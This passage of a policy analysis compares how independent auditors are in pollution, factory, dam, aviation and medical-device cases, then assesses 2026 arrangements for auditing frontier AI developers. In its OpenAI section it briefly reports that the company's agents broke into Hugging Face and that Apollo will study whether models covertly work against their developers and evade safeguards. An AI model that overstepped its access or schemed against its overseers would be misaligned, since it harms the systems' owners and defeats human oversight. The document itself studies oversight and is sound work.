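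The evidence about two of the parts, accuracy pay and repeat readings, is weaker. Reported pollution at the assigned plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Something else could have changed at the same time, though the comparison plants showed no such jump. Audit firms became more accurate after a client's readings had recently been repeated, even at plants that had hired them directly, probably because they realised someone might check there too.

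Duflo and colleagues think that the parts of the reform depend on each other. If a central fund paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants would look for a lenient one. Repeat readings would do little if auditors could still win work by being known as lenient. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid less than an audit costs, they would invent more figures. This argument from incentives is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. They also warn that the findings may not apply to other sectors or countries.

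Pollution audits are easier to check than functional safety assessments, because a second technician can measure the same chimney ten days later. A second assessor of the vessel's trip could check whether someone had copied the 2.6 bar figure correctly, but could only add another opinion on a debatable point, such as whether a missing leakage test matters.

### What factory auditors write down

Large retailers often buy from factories they do not own and hire auditors to check them for child labour, blocked fire exits or unpaid wages. These audits can fail badly. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) mentions a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012, weeks before a fire killed hundreds of workers there, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

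Short and colleagues analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all by one large auditing company between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory, so fixed differences between factories, such as industry, could not distort the results. Auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

| Difference between audits | Effect on recorded violations |
| --- | --- |
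| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer (5.9 instead of 6.5) |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer (6.2 instead of 6.5) |
| The best-trained auditor had taken one more course | 0.14 more per audit |
| The team was all women, instead of all men | 6% more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all men | 7% more |

Both results about ties to the factory are consistent with the argument for independence. The effect of a familiar auditor occurs even though the auditor's employer has not changed. Under IEC's levels of independence, an auditor who returned for a fifth year in a row would be rated as independent as in the first year.

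The effects are small, however. By these estimates, four or five extra training courses would offset the effect of the factory paying. Training may therefore matter as much as payment, which supports the concern that independent auditors know too little.

Payment matters much less here than in Gujarat, probably in part because the buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. A factory that paid for its audit could rarely shop around for a lenient auditor, whereas the Gujarat plants could and did. If this explanation is right, who picks the auditor matters more than who pays.

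The evidence is also weaker than an experiment would provide. Nobody repeated these audits, so a low count could mean a careless auditor or a good factory. The auditing company said it assigned staff by language and availability, which makes hidden bias less likely, but Short and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule it out and call for randomised experiments.

Counts of violations also miss what auditors find and leave out. Human Rights Watch collected accounts from auditors who had been asked to delete findings, or to pass on serious ones orally or in a separate email to keep them out of the report. Such auditors may have inspected well, but anyone relying on the report would not know what had been left out.

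### The Brumadinho dam

Accidents are poor evidence of how often audits work, because investigators study the audits that failed and nobody counts the accidents that audits prevented. They are more useful for showing where the checks failed in a particular case.

A dam holding waste from an iron ore mine near Brumadinho, in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people. The mine belonged to Vale, which needed an outside firm to declare the dam stable. According to Fox News (2019), Vale fired two auditing firms that refused to certify the dam and then hired TÜV SÜD, a German testing company.

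In *Brazil dam*, Hill (2019) reported for the BBC that emails seized by investigators show TÜV SÜD employees knew for about a year of liquefaction at the dam. Liquefaction occurs when wet, packed waste loses its strength and starts to flow. The employees' own analyses put the dam below the official safety level. TÜV SÜD's Brazilian subsidiary still issued a stability declaration four months before the collapse, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Complaint filed against TÜV SÜD in Germany over role in Brumadinho dam*. In a later account, the Centre writes that the staff reached the required result by switching to new, faulty calculation methods.

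TÜV SÜD was a separate company from another country, so it was organisationally independent of Vale. But Vale chose it, and if the report about the two earlier firms is right, everyone involved could see what happened to auditors who refused.

A refusal offers little protection if the owner can ask another firm. If each firm would independently refuse to certify a dangerous dam 80% of the time, an owner who asks one firm gets a certificate 20% of the time. An owner who can ask up to three gets one 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), although no firm has become less strict. People downstream see only the certificate, not how many firms refused. In Gujarat, random assignment prevented owners from asking another auditor.

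Both companies deny the main charge. TÜV SÜD says that the declaration described the dam's condition at the time and came with a very comprehensive report. Vale used the certificate in its own defence by saying, according to Fox News, that internal and external audits had shown the dam to be sound.

The legal cases are unresolved. Prosecutors in Minas Gerais allege that the two companies colluded and hid the dam's critical condition (Agência Brasil, 2021). Vale, TÜV SÜD and 16 individuals became defendants in Brazil in January 2023. In Germany, the Munich public prosecutor said in May 2026 that its investigation would probably end in late 2026 or early 2027. Much of this account comes from seized emails and prosecutors' claims, which a court may still see differently.

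### The Boeing 737 MAX

Vale had to get its certificate from outside the company, but Boeing's own employees did part of the checking of the 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in less than five months. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve every new type of aircraft, but under a programme mandated by Congress it delegates some of this work to manufacturers, as Good Morning America explains. The people who did this work at Boeing, known as authorized representatives, were Boeing employees acting on the FAA's behalf.

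The majority staff of the House Transportation Committee investigated the crashes for 18 months. In its press release, *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), the committee blames them on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of openness among Boeing's managers, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

Concerns stalled both inside Boeing and inside the FAA. In 2016 a Boeing authorized representative raised concerns within the company but did not pass them to the FAA, and Boeing made no adequate change to the design. According to Business Jet Traveler's summary of the House Transportation Committee's report, the committee documented several cases in which representatives failed to disclose information that could have made the aircraft safer. The FAA also sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to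 Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*.

The representative in the 2016 case noticed something but did not report it. Such representatives report to one organisation but work for another, which controls their careers. The FAA's experts did not work for Boeing, but their own agency overruled them. Separation from the manufacturer therefore protects an examiner's opinion only if the people who receive it are willing to act on it.

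An independent examiner might not have caught the engineers' faulty assumptions either, because the examiner might have made the same ones. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, described the aircraft as "compliant and not safe", which suggests that even a careful check against the rules would have passed it. The report was also written by one party's staff, although its factual findings about particular representatives are specific enough for others to check.

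Aviation ranked lowest in the earlier comparison of independence rules, and the regulator's approval was the main reason not to worry about that. On the 737 MAX, Boeing itself did part of the work behind that approval. In December 2020, Congress passed a law to tighten the FAA's oversight of delegated certification, but it kept delegation in place. A later Senate Commerce Committee report, based on whistleblowers' accounts, described understaffed FAA offices and a continued risk of undue pressure on the people who do delegated work.

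### The PIP breast implants

In the third case, the examiner was an outside company, and nobody seems to have overruled it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, needed European certification to sell its breast implants. EU law assigns certification to notified bodies, organisations that governments designate to examine manufacturers. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a German company separate from TÜV SÜD.

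According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest court for civil cases, TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. It also certified the design of the implants in 2004 and 2009. Auditors from TÜV Rheinland's French sister company carried out or took part in the visits. From October 2002, PIP filled implants with a cheap silicone gel instead of the one in its approved design. None of the audits revealed this, but inspectors from the French health products agency found it on a two-day visit in March 2010.

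TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that the company's job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the implants. PIP gave the auditors extensive false documentation and hid anything that pointed to another gel. The criminal courts accepted that PIP had defrauded TÜV Rheinland too, and that finding became final in 2018.

EU law supports part of this defence. A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV Rheinland would have noticed the fraud if it had read PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, the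 notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations.

The French court decided that such evidence had existed and that the auditors could have seen it. The auditors checked PIP's purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009. In 2004, PIP bought none of the approved gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the three previous years together. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the purchasing database but did not falsify its records of approved gel purchases. Anyone who compared gel purchases with implant production could have seen that they did not match.

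TÜV Rheinland replied that this check would have been difficult, because an auditor would have had to pick one gel out of many raw materials and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. It said nobody would do that without a prior suspicion. This is partly fair, since a mismatch is easy to see once you know where to look. But the mismatch in 2004 was extreme, and auditors told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit.

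The rules were too narrow, and the auditors did less than the rules required. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The French court concluded that an unannounced visit would necessarily have exposed the fraud, and that a simple question to the gel's supplier would have confirmed it. Greater independence would have added little, since the court faulted the auditors for missing the fraud, not for concealing it. The EU's 2017 regulation on medical devices later required routine unannounced audits.

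The French courts took a decade to reach this position. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV Rheinland responsible in 2013. An appeal court reversed this, but the Cour de cassation quashed the reversal in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In 2021, another appeal court accepted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 whose documents did not prove they had the certified model (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence, *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon*, 2021).

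In its 2023 ruling, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had breached its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. It overturned the part of the decision that held the company responsible for implants from as early as April 2001, before the fraud had begun, and sent the remaining questions to an appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two 2024 rulings in which the Cour de cassation again held that the certifier could be liable.

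In January 2026, the Toulon court ordered the first final compensation for 371 women, between €6,000 and €47,000 each. The victims' lawyer expected similar decisions over the next two years, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*.

### Do people trust independent audits more?

The evidence above mostly concerns whether independence makes audits more accurate, which is a separate question from whether it makes people believe them. Neither the Gujarat experiment nor the study of factory audits measured what the public believed or isolated the effect of independence on trust.

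In the Gujarat study, people who knew how plants chose their auditors distrusted the old audits, even though outside companies had done them. The regulator gave the reports little more than a formal review, and industry went to court to have the audit requirement scrapped, complaining that the regulator did not follow up on the audits.

The plants' later actions are stronger evidence than anyone's statements. The dirtiest plants spent money on cleaning up once the new rules applied, presumably because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports and act on them. These plants had a lot at stake, and the regulator had written to tell them about the change, so they knew much more than a member of the public usually does.

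Professional buyers seem to be more trusting than the Gujarat regulator was. Short and colleagues cite research suggesting that managers tend to take their factory auditors' independence and objectivity for granted. The managers they interviewed chose auditing firms carefully but mostly let the firm decide whom to send, although the choice of auditor affects what the report contains.

Patients were even further away. The European mark that PIP obtained through TÜV Rheinland's certificate opened markets in more than 60 countries, according to Swissinfo, and surgeons implanted PIP's products in tens of thousands of people. This is consistent with trust in the certificate but does not prove it, because PIP's implants were also cheap and many patients had probably never heard of the certifier. If patients did trust the certificate, O'Neill would say their trust was misplaced, because it gave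 them much less information than it seemed to.

Surveys could measure trust more directly, but the results depend heavily on how the questions are worded. Most people would probably say yes if asked whether independent checks would make them trust a technology more, because the question makes the checks sound good and saying yes requires no trade-off. If a question combines independent audits, government oversight and safety testing, the answers cannot show which of them people care about.

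A better study would describe the same product and the same favourable verdict to randomly chosen groups, and change only the description of the auditor. One group would read that the maker's own staff did the audit, another that the maker chose and paid an outside firm, and a third that someone else chose and paid the firm. The researchers would record both what people said and what they did, such as whether they bought the product or how much they would pay for it.

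Comparing the second and third groups would be the most useful. Both would be reading about an outside firm, so the same answers from both would mean that people respond to the word "independent" and overlook who picked the auditor. Such people would have trusted the old Gujarat audits as much as the new ones.

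## How independent are audits of AI systems now?

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (frontier AI developers), began to let outsiders examine their safety work from the inside. Both call these outsiders independent, but the auditors that the Gujarat plants hired for themselves could also have been called independent. The two companies differ in what they let examiners see and publish, and each gives some examiners better terms than others.

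### What researchers call an AI audit

Before 2026, most writing on AI audits was academic. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed one part of it: audits that look at how an AI system works with its data, its users and other software, and not at the model alone. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. They then compared these with three conditions that they drew from aerospace practice:

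1. The auditor is independent and external.
2. The process is systematic and traceable, and follows a standard or certification framework.
3. The evidence comes from the same level as the fault, so a fault in the whole system needs a test of the whole system.

The 58 papers met the third condition only because the reviewers had selected papers that looked beyond the model. They did badly on the other two conditions. Most involved no external, independent auditor, and nearly three-quarters took an internal approach. Only 26 used the word "auditor". Fewer than 5% (at most two papers) referred to an established standard or certification.

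Two-thirds of the 58 papers divided the work among several roles, and the system's own developers took part in 27. There can be good reasons to share the work. In one audit of a radiology system, a radiologist and a data scientist had to review together every case where the AI had failed. But when several people contribute, it is often unclear who is responsible for the verdict, and developers who take part are judging their own work.

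These figures describe the research literature better than they describe practice. About two-thirds of the papers propose a method without applying an existing one, and such papers have less need to name an auditor. The reviewers searched the databases in November 2024, before any of the arrangements described below, and left out ISO standards. Their first condition is also stricter than IEC 61508, which accepts an in-house examiner who is separate enough from the project. Some of the internal audits might therefore qualify at the lowest of the standard's three levels, though developers' audits of their own work would not.

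Aviation does not fully meet the first condition either. Boeing's own employees did part of the regulator's checking of the 737 MAX, and Davis and colleagues begin with that aircraft's crashes as a warning to the AI industry.

### Testing a model and auditing a developer

Davis and colleagues conclude that these audits resemble evaluations more than formal audits. An evaluation tests how an AI system behaves, whereas an audit in the functional safety sense examines the procedures of the people who build it.

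Suppose a developer's safety plan requires staff to test the release version of every new model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above a limit. An outside evaluator asks the newest model 500 dangerous questions and finds that it scores below the limit. This result is useful, but it covers only one model on one occasion.

An auditor would start with the company's records, checking whether staff ran the test before the release date and on the right version for each of the last ten releases, and whether anyone raised the limit after a model had exceeded it. The auditor would also ask whether 500 questions in English could reveal the danger at all. If staff had skipped the test for three of the ten releases, the evaluator's good result on the newest model would not reveal that.

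Most outside checks of AI models before 2026 were evaluations. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys developers about safety, that government institutes and three private laboratories had tested its o3 model before release. The testers received early versions and final candidates. OpenAI calls this open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods to make a claim about a particular capability. For GPT-5, the subjects included deception, hacking and planning laboratory work.

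Some outside work goes further. The non-profit METR, which evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. For a pilot review in 2025, METR read internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key employees. When it reviewed part of the February 2026 report, it judged, among other things, whether Anthropic had given enough information to support its main claims. This is close to a functional safety assessment, because the reviewer reaches a verdict on the claim itself. However, the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, and METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

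Evaluators also lack an agreed method. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body that represents developers, wrote that few organisations could assess frontier models rigorously and securely, and that the lack of technical standards could make assessments inconsistent. Developers might prefer not to be bound by standards yet, but the Forum has no obvious reason to exaggerate this weakness.

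### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. As the National Law Review summarises it, each company should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
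2. An internal team determines whether the controls are working and whether staff are fixing the problems found.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives the reports of both and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no legal duty or penalty, and no agency supervises it, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting with officials on 3 December to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for the controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date. Stan (2026) points out in *White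 House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Under these deadlines, the companies may hire their auditors a month before the audit criteria exist. At least at first, the criteria will be each company's own internal standards, so full conformity may mean little.

The third layer has a similar weakness. It covers whether the controls work as intended but not whether they suit their purpose, and IEC 61508 requires an auditor to ask both. An auditor with this brief would not have to mention that the vessel's valve test cannot reveal a leak. The December statement gives yet another description of the job, monitoring "model safety", which sounds more like testing models than auditing a company.

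The internal team's independence will depend on whom it answers to. If its members work in the group that trains the models, under a manager who has to meet a release date, they would at best count as independent persons under IEC 61508. A team under a different manager could count as an independent department. The board committee helps because it lets the team bypass management, but Boeing's authorized representatives could also do this and did not always do so.

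### The auditors' complaint

Auditors have criticised the third layer. Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article in Fortune, that the Accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Desai gives the example of a firm that agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report on controls it helped to design.

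An auditor at A-LIGN, another assessment firm, makes a similar complaint in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026). According to the article's summary, a credible market protects the public and "protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut".

Both firms have a commercial interest in what the rules require. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, as the Fortune article discloses, and rules that demanded accreditation would favour established audit firms over research groups such as METR. A-LIGN would gain from any rule that kept out cheaper competitors. But readers can easily check the complaint against the Accord, and the National Law Review, which doesn't sell audits, lists the same gaps. It adds that the Accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results, so the public may have to rely on the companies' own accounts of them.

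A minimum standard would matter more for audits of AI systems than for certification of pressure transmitters. A buyer who doubts a transmitter's certificate can look up the certifier's accreditation and read the checklist, but nobody can yet do this for an audit under the Accord.

### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have both named outside examiners. The other four signatories have until 31 December to hire theirs.

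Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm whose AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards. In October Anthropic added METR and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that, to be independent, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

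Among outside evaluators, METR has the best terms. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question publicly without revealing the redacted information.

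The other evaluators have less access and weaker publication rights. Anthropic is developing three tiers of evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the second tier receive less information but may publish without approval, subject to the same kind of redactions. Those in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, in the first tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

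The need for approval makes a first-tier verdict less informative to outsiders, even if the evaluator is honest. If the public sees only the reports that Anthropic approves, it cannot tell whether Anthropic blocked unfavorable ones. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after the review.

METR's funding helps its independence. It said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it should find it easier to stop working with a developer than a firm that depends on fees would.

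Accenture's independence is harder to judge. In Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies say that each expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. If part of Anthropic's investment pays for Accenture's services, Accenture could hardly avoid some financial dependence on Anthropic. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, so a very damaging report could hurt its own sales. But it has many other clients, and by DeAngelo's argument a large firm has more to lose if it is caught covering up for one of them. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

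### OpenAI's assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The announcement came after OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face in July. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit investigated the break-in, spending six days on site.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a different job for each of the four assessors. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment (whether models pursue what their developers intend) and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models while OpenAI trains them, mainly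 to inform OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish its findings. Goodfire will also help to debug the models, which makes it partly a consultant, a role that accredited certifiers may not take on for their clients.

Apollo's terms are the best documented. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the disclosure terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

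Access to staff is narrower still. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may talk to. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. None of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages. These terms are much weaker than the right of access in the 1997 draft of IEC 61508, and under them an engineer in the Boeing representative's position could not speak to Apollo in confidence.

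Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the assessors' teams, and that METR's work will be less extensive than METR itself has proposed for such assessments. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so its choice of emphasis deserves some caution, but it takes most of these limits from announcements by OpenAI and the assessors. With these limits, the assessments also fall short of the employee-like access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

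OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Its rules also cover disputes, conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which the Accord does not cover. A limited assessment is better than none, as long as its limits are published and readers notice them. Apollo has promised to list the questions it could not assess.

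### Independent of whom?

Because METR works for both companies, its staff can compare them, and it does not depend on either one for all its work. But if METR's methods miss a certain kind of danger, both companies will probably be falsely reassured.

Evaluators can also lack independence in appearance for reasons unrelated to the developer. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, reports that administration officials had distrusted the best-qualified safety groups because of ties to effective altruism. The movement's supporters try to work out which actions would benefit others most, and generally favour slowing AI development.

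An evaluator that wants to slow AI down has a motive to exaggerate faults and none to hide them. Its unfavourable reports therefore deserve extra scrutiny, while a favourable one is more convincing than the same report from a firm that sells AI services. IEC 61508 does not cover an examiner's opinions. A rule against intellectual ties, like the one in the draft railway standard, would be hard to apply to AI evaluation, because an evaluator with no such ties to the field would probably not be competent.

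### Government testing and state law

Government institutes in the United States and Britain test some models before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with both institutes. A June 2026 presidential order created another voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

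The institutes are managerially and financially independent of developers, who do not choose the individual testers. Their weakness is that a developer can decline to submit a model, perhaps because it fears a bad result, so the absence of a test might be more informative than any test result. Like the private laboratories, the institutes mostly test models rather than audit procedures.

Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, will go further than the Accord in one respect, by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to undergo independent audits.

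The Accord lets developers choose whether to be audited, but under the Illinois requirement, skipping the audit will be illegal. Much will still depend on how strictly regulators interpret "independent". Auditors who own no shares in a developer can still depend on it to renew their contract each year.

### European rules and ISO certificates

The EU's AI Act is stricter about documentation than about who assesses a system. For most uses it classes as high-risk, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets credit, the system's provider carries out its own conformity assessment, called internal control, with no outside examiner. Amendments in 2026 postponed the duties for these systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

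Under the EU's AI Act, outside examiners called notified bodies assess AI systems mainly in two cases. Systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features need a notified body if the provider has not fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. AI that forms a safety component of a product such as a medical device follows that product's existing rules, which often involve a notified body. The provider usually chooses the notified body, as PIP chose TÜV Rheinland. The Act gives notified bodies more access than the court in the PIP case found they had to seek, including access to training data and, if other checks are not enough, the model itself.

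General-purpose models come under separate duties, which developers can meet by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code asks signatories to have qualified, independent external evaluators test their riskiest models alongside their own staff. A developer can do without external evaluators if the model is as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if the developer searches early and finds nobody suitable. The second exception could prove important because few qualified organisations are available. Developers report the test results to a regulator, the EU's AI Office.

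The audits covered by ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, are closer to audits in the functional safety sense. The standard sets requirements for firms that certify a company's AI management system (its policies and procedures for developing or using AI) against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021, so the bans on consultancy and the two-year wait after internal audit work apply to these firms too. A certificate attests that the company manages AI in an orderly way, but it does not certify any model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach, which is a weaker claim than saying OpenAI is certified.

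### The arrangements compared

The last column shows the highest level of IEC 61508 that each arrangement could reach. Illinois is not in the table because its first audits are not due until 2028.

| Arrangement | Who appoints the examiner | Who pays | What access | Who receives the report | IEC 61508 level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer's internal team (Accord) | Developer | Developer | Internal systems | Board committee | Depends on the reporting line |
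| External auditor (Accord) | Developer | Presumably the developer | Not specified | Board committee | Independent organisation |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR has its own funding | Close to an employee's, with exclusions | The public, after redactions | Independent organisation |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Apollo, but OpenAI can approve team members | Not public | Selected models, data and staff | The public, after redactions | Independent organisation |
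| Government testing before release | The institute, if the developer agrees | Government | Models, by agreement | Developer, and the public in part | Independent organisation |
| EU AI Act, internal control | Nobody outside | Provider | Full | Provider, and regulators on request | None |
| EU AI Act, notified body | Usually the provider | Provider | Documents, data and, if necessary, the model | Provider, with notice to authorities | Independent organisation |
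| EU Code of Practice, external evaluators | Developer | Presumably the developer | The model under test | AI Office, through the developer | Independent organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42006 certifier | Company | Company | Procedures, records and staff | Company | Independent organisation |

In six of these nine, the examined company selects or can approve an examiner from a separate organisation, and all six could reach the highest level of independence in IEC 61508. That level does not distinguish METR, which can publish over Anthropic's objections, from an auditor who reports only to a board. It would not have distinguished Gujarat's old auditors from its new ones either, since both worked for separate firms.

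No arrangement in the table copies the Gujarat reform, where somebody other than the plant assigned the auditor and a central fund paid. Government testing comes closest, but the developer can refuse to take part. A developer that disliked its evaluators could also replace them, as Vale reportedly did before the Brumadinho collapse. The AI companies would find it harder to do this quietly, because they have publicly named their evaluators, and journalists would notice if METR stopped working with Anthropic. An auditor that a company hires under the Accord but never names would not have that protection.

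## Should AI audits meet the functional safety requirement?

The argument for holding AI audits to the functional safety requirement runs as follows:

1. A frontier AI model could do as much harm as the systems that functional safety standards cover.
2. The people it could harm cannot inspect it and have to rely on someone who can.
3. The developer gains from a good verdict, so its own verdict is weak evidence.
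4. Safety engineering already has a graded rule for dangerous systems, which demands a more independent examiner as the possible harm grows.
5. AI audits should therefore demand at least as much independence as that rule would.

Few people dispute that outsiders cannot inspect a model. Publishing more about it would help only a little, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. How much harm a model could do is more contested, but the argument requires only that the harm be possible.

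The graded independence tables in the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 apply to assessors, not auditors. The appeal to safety engineering therefore works only for AI audits that end in a judgment on the developer's safeguards, which is the kind most people who call for AI audits want.

### Where the argument comes from

*Governing AI safety through independent audits* (Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues, 2021) proposed independent audits for highly automated systems such as self-driving cars and medical software. The twenty people who wrote it included NASA staff, a reinsurer and a former chairman of the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Under their scheme, a company would assess the risks before using a system, keep records like those of an aircraft's flight recorder, and show that the system follows local rules. Auditors would check all this against yes-or-no criteria. Insurers could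 refuse to cover a company without an audit, courts could consider the lack of an audit in negligence cases, and regulators could require one.

Falco and colleagues cite safety standards for machinery and robots on risk assessment, but they take their model of independence from accounting. In 1973, US regulators made listed companies adopt common accounting principles in less than 18 months. Falco and colleagues write that people now trust independently audited accounts, except in cases of fraud such as Enron. That is a large exception, because readers most need the auditor to be independent when there is fraud. Enron had an outside auditor, and the United States responded to the scandal by creating a board to oversee auditors.

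*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) brought the argument closer to functional safety. It criticizes AI researchers for borrowing the vocabulary of safety engineering without its discipline, and in particular for treating a system as safe if it does what its makers intend. A trip that closes the valve at 6.2 bar, as specified, does what its makers intended, but it is still unsafe if that pressure is too high. Safety engineers start from the harm a system could do and work back to what it must never do, and they do this for a defined use. Aviation regulators, for example, approve a particular aircraft design for particular conditions. Khlaaf's argument concerns what an auditor should examine and does not settle whom the auditor should work for.

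Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that developers who expect their models to become dangerous should accept the practices of aviation and nuclear power, including audits of the whole development process as well as the finished model. They also reject internal audit as a source of public assurance, comparing a developer that relies on it to a business that declines an outside audit of its accounts because it has already checked them itself.

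None of this determines how independent an AI auditor should be. Bloomfield and Rushby mention that critical systems need different levels of independence depending on how much is at stake, but they do not work out the level for an AI model. One could try to do so using the tables in IEC 61508.

### Applying the rule to a frontier model

IEC 61508 covers protective systems, and a general-purpose AI model is not one. The model is more like the vessel, and the closest counterpart to the vessel's trip is a safeguard around the model. Suppose a developer's newest model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, and the developer relies on a filter, a second program that reads requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The filter fails on demand when it lets a dangerous answer through.

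The standard sets the assessor's independence for design work by SIL. Nobody can give the filter a credible SIL, because that requires numbers for how often people will make dangerous requests and how much risk society will tolerate. Khlaaf doubts that anyone can yet produce such numbers for AI systems. The standard's other scale sets independence only by the harm a failure would cause. That scale governs phases such as hazard analysis and operation, so using it for the whole audit goes slightly beyond the rule.

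| If the safeguard fails | Harm | Minimum for a familiar, simple design | Minimum for a novel or complex design |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model gives wrong medical advice and a patient dies | One death | Independent person | Independent department |
| The model, running a chemical plant, causes an explosion | Several deaths | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| The model helps someone to release a biological weapon | Very many deaths | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

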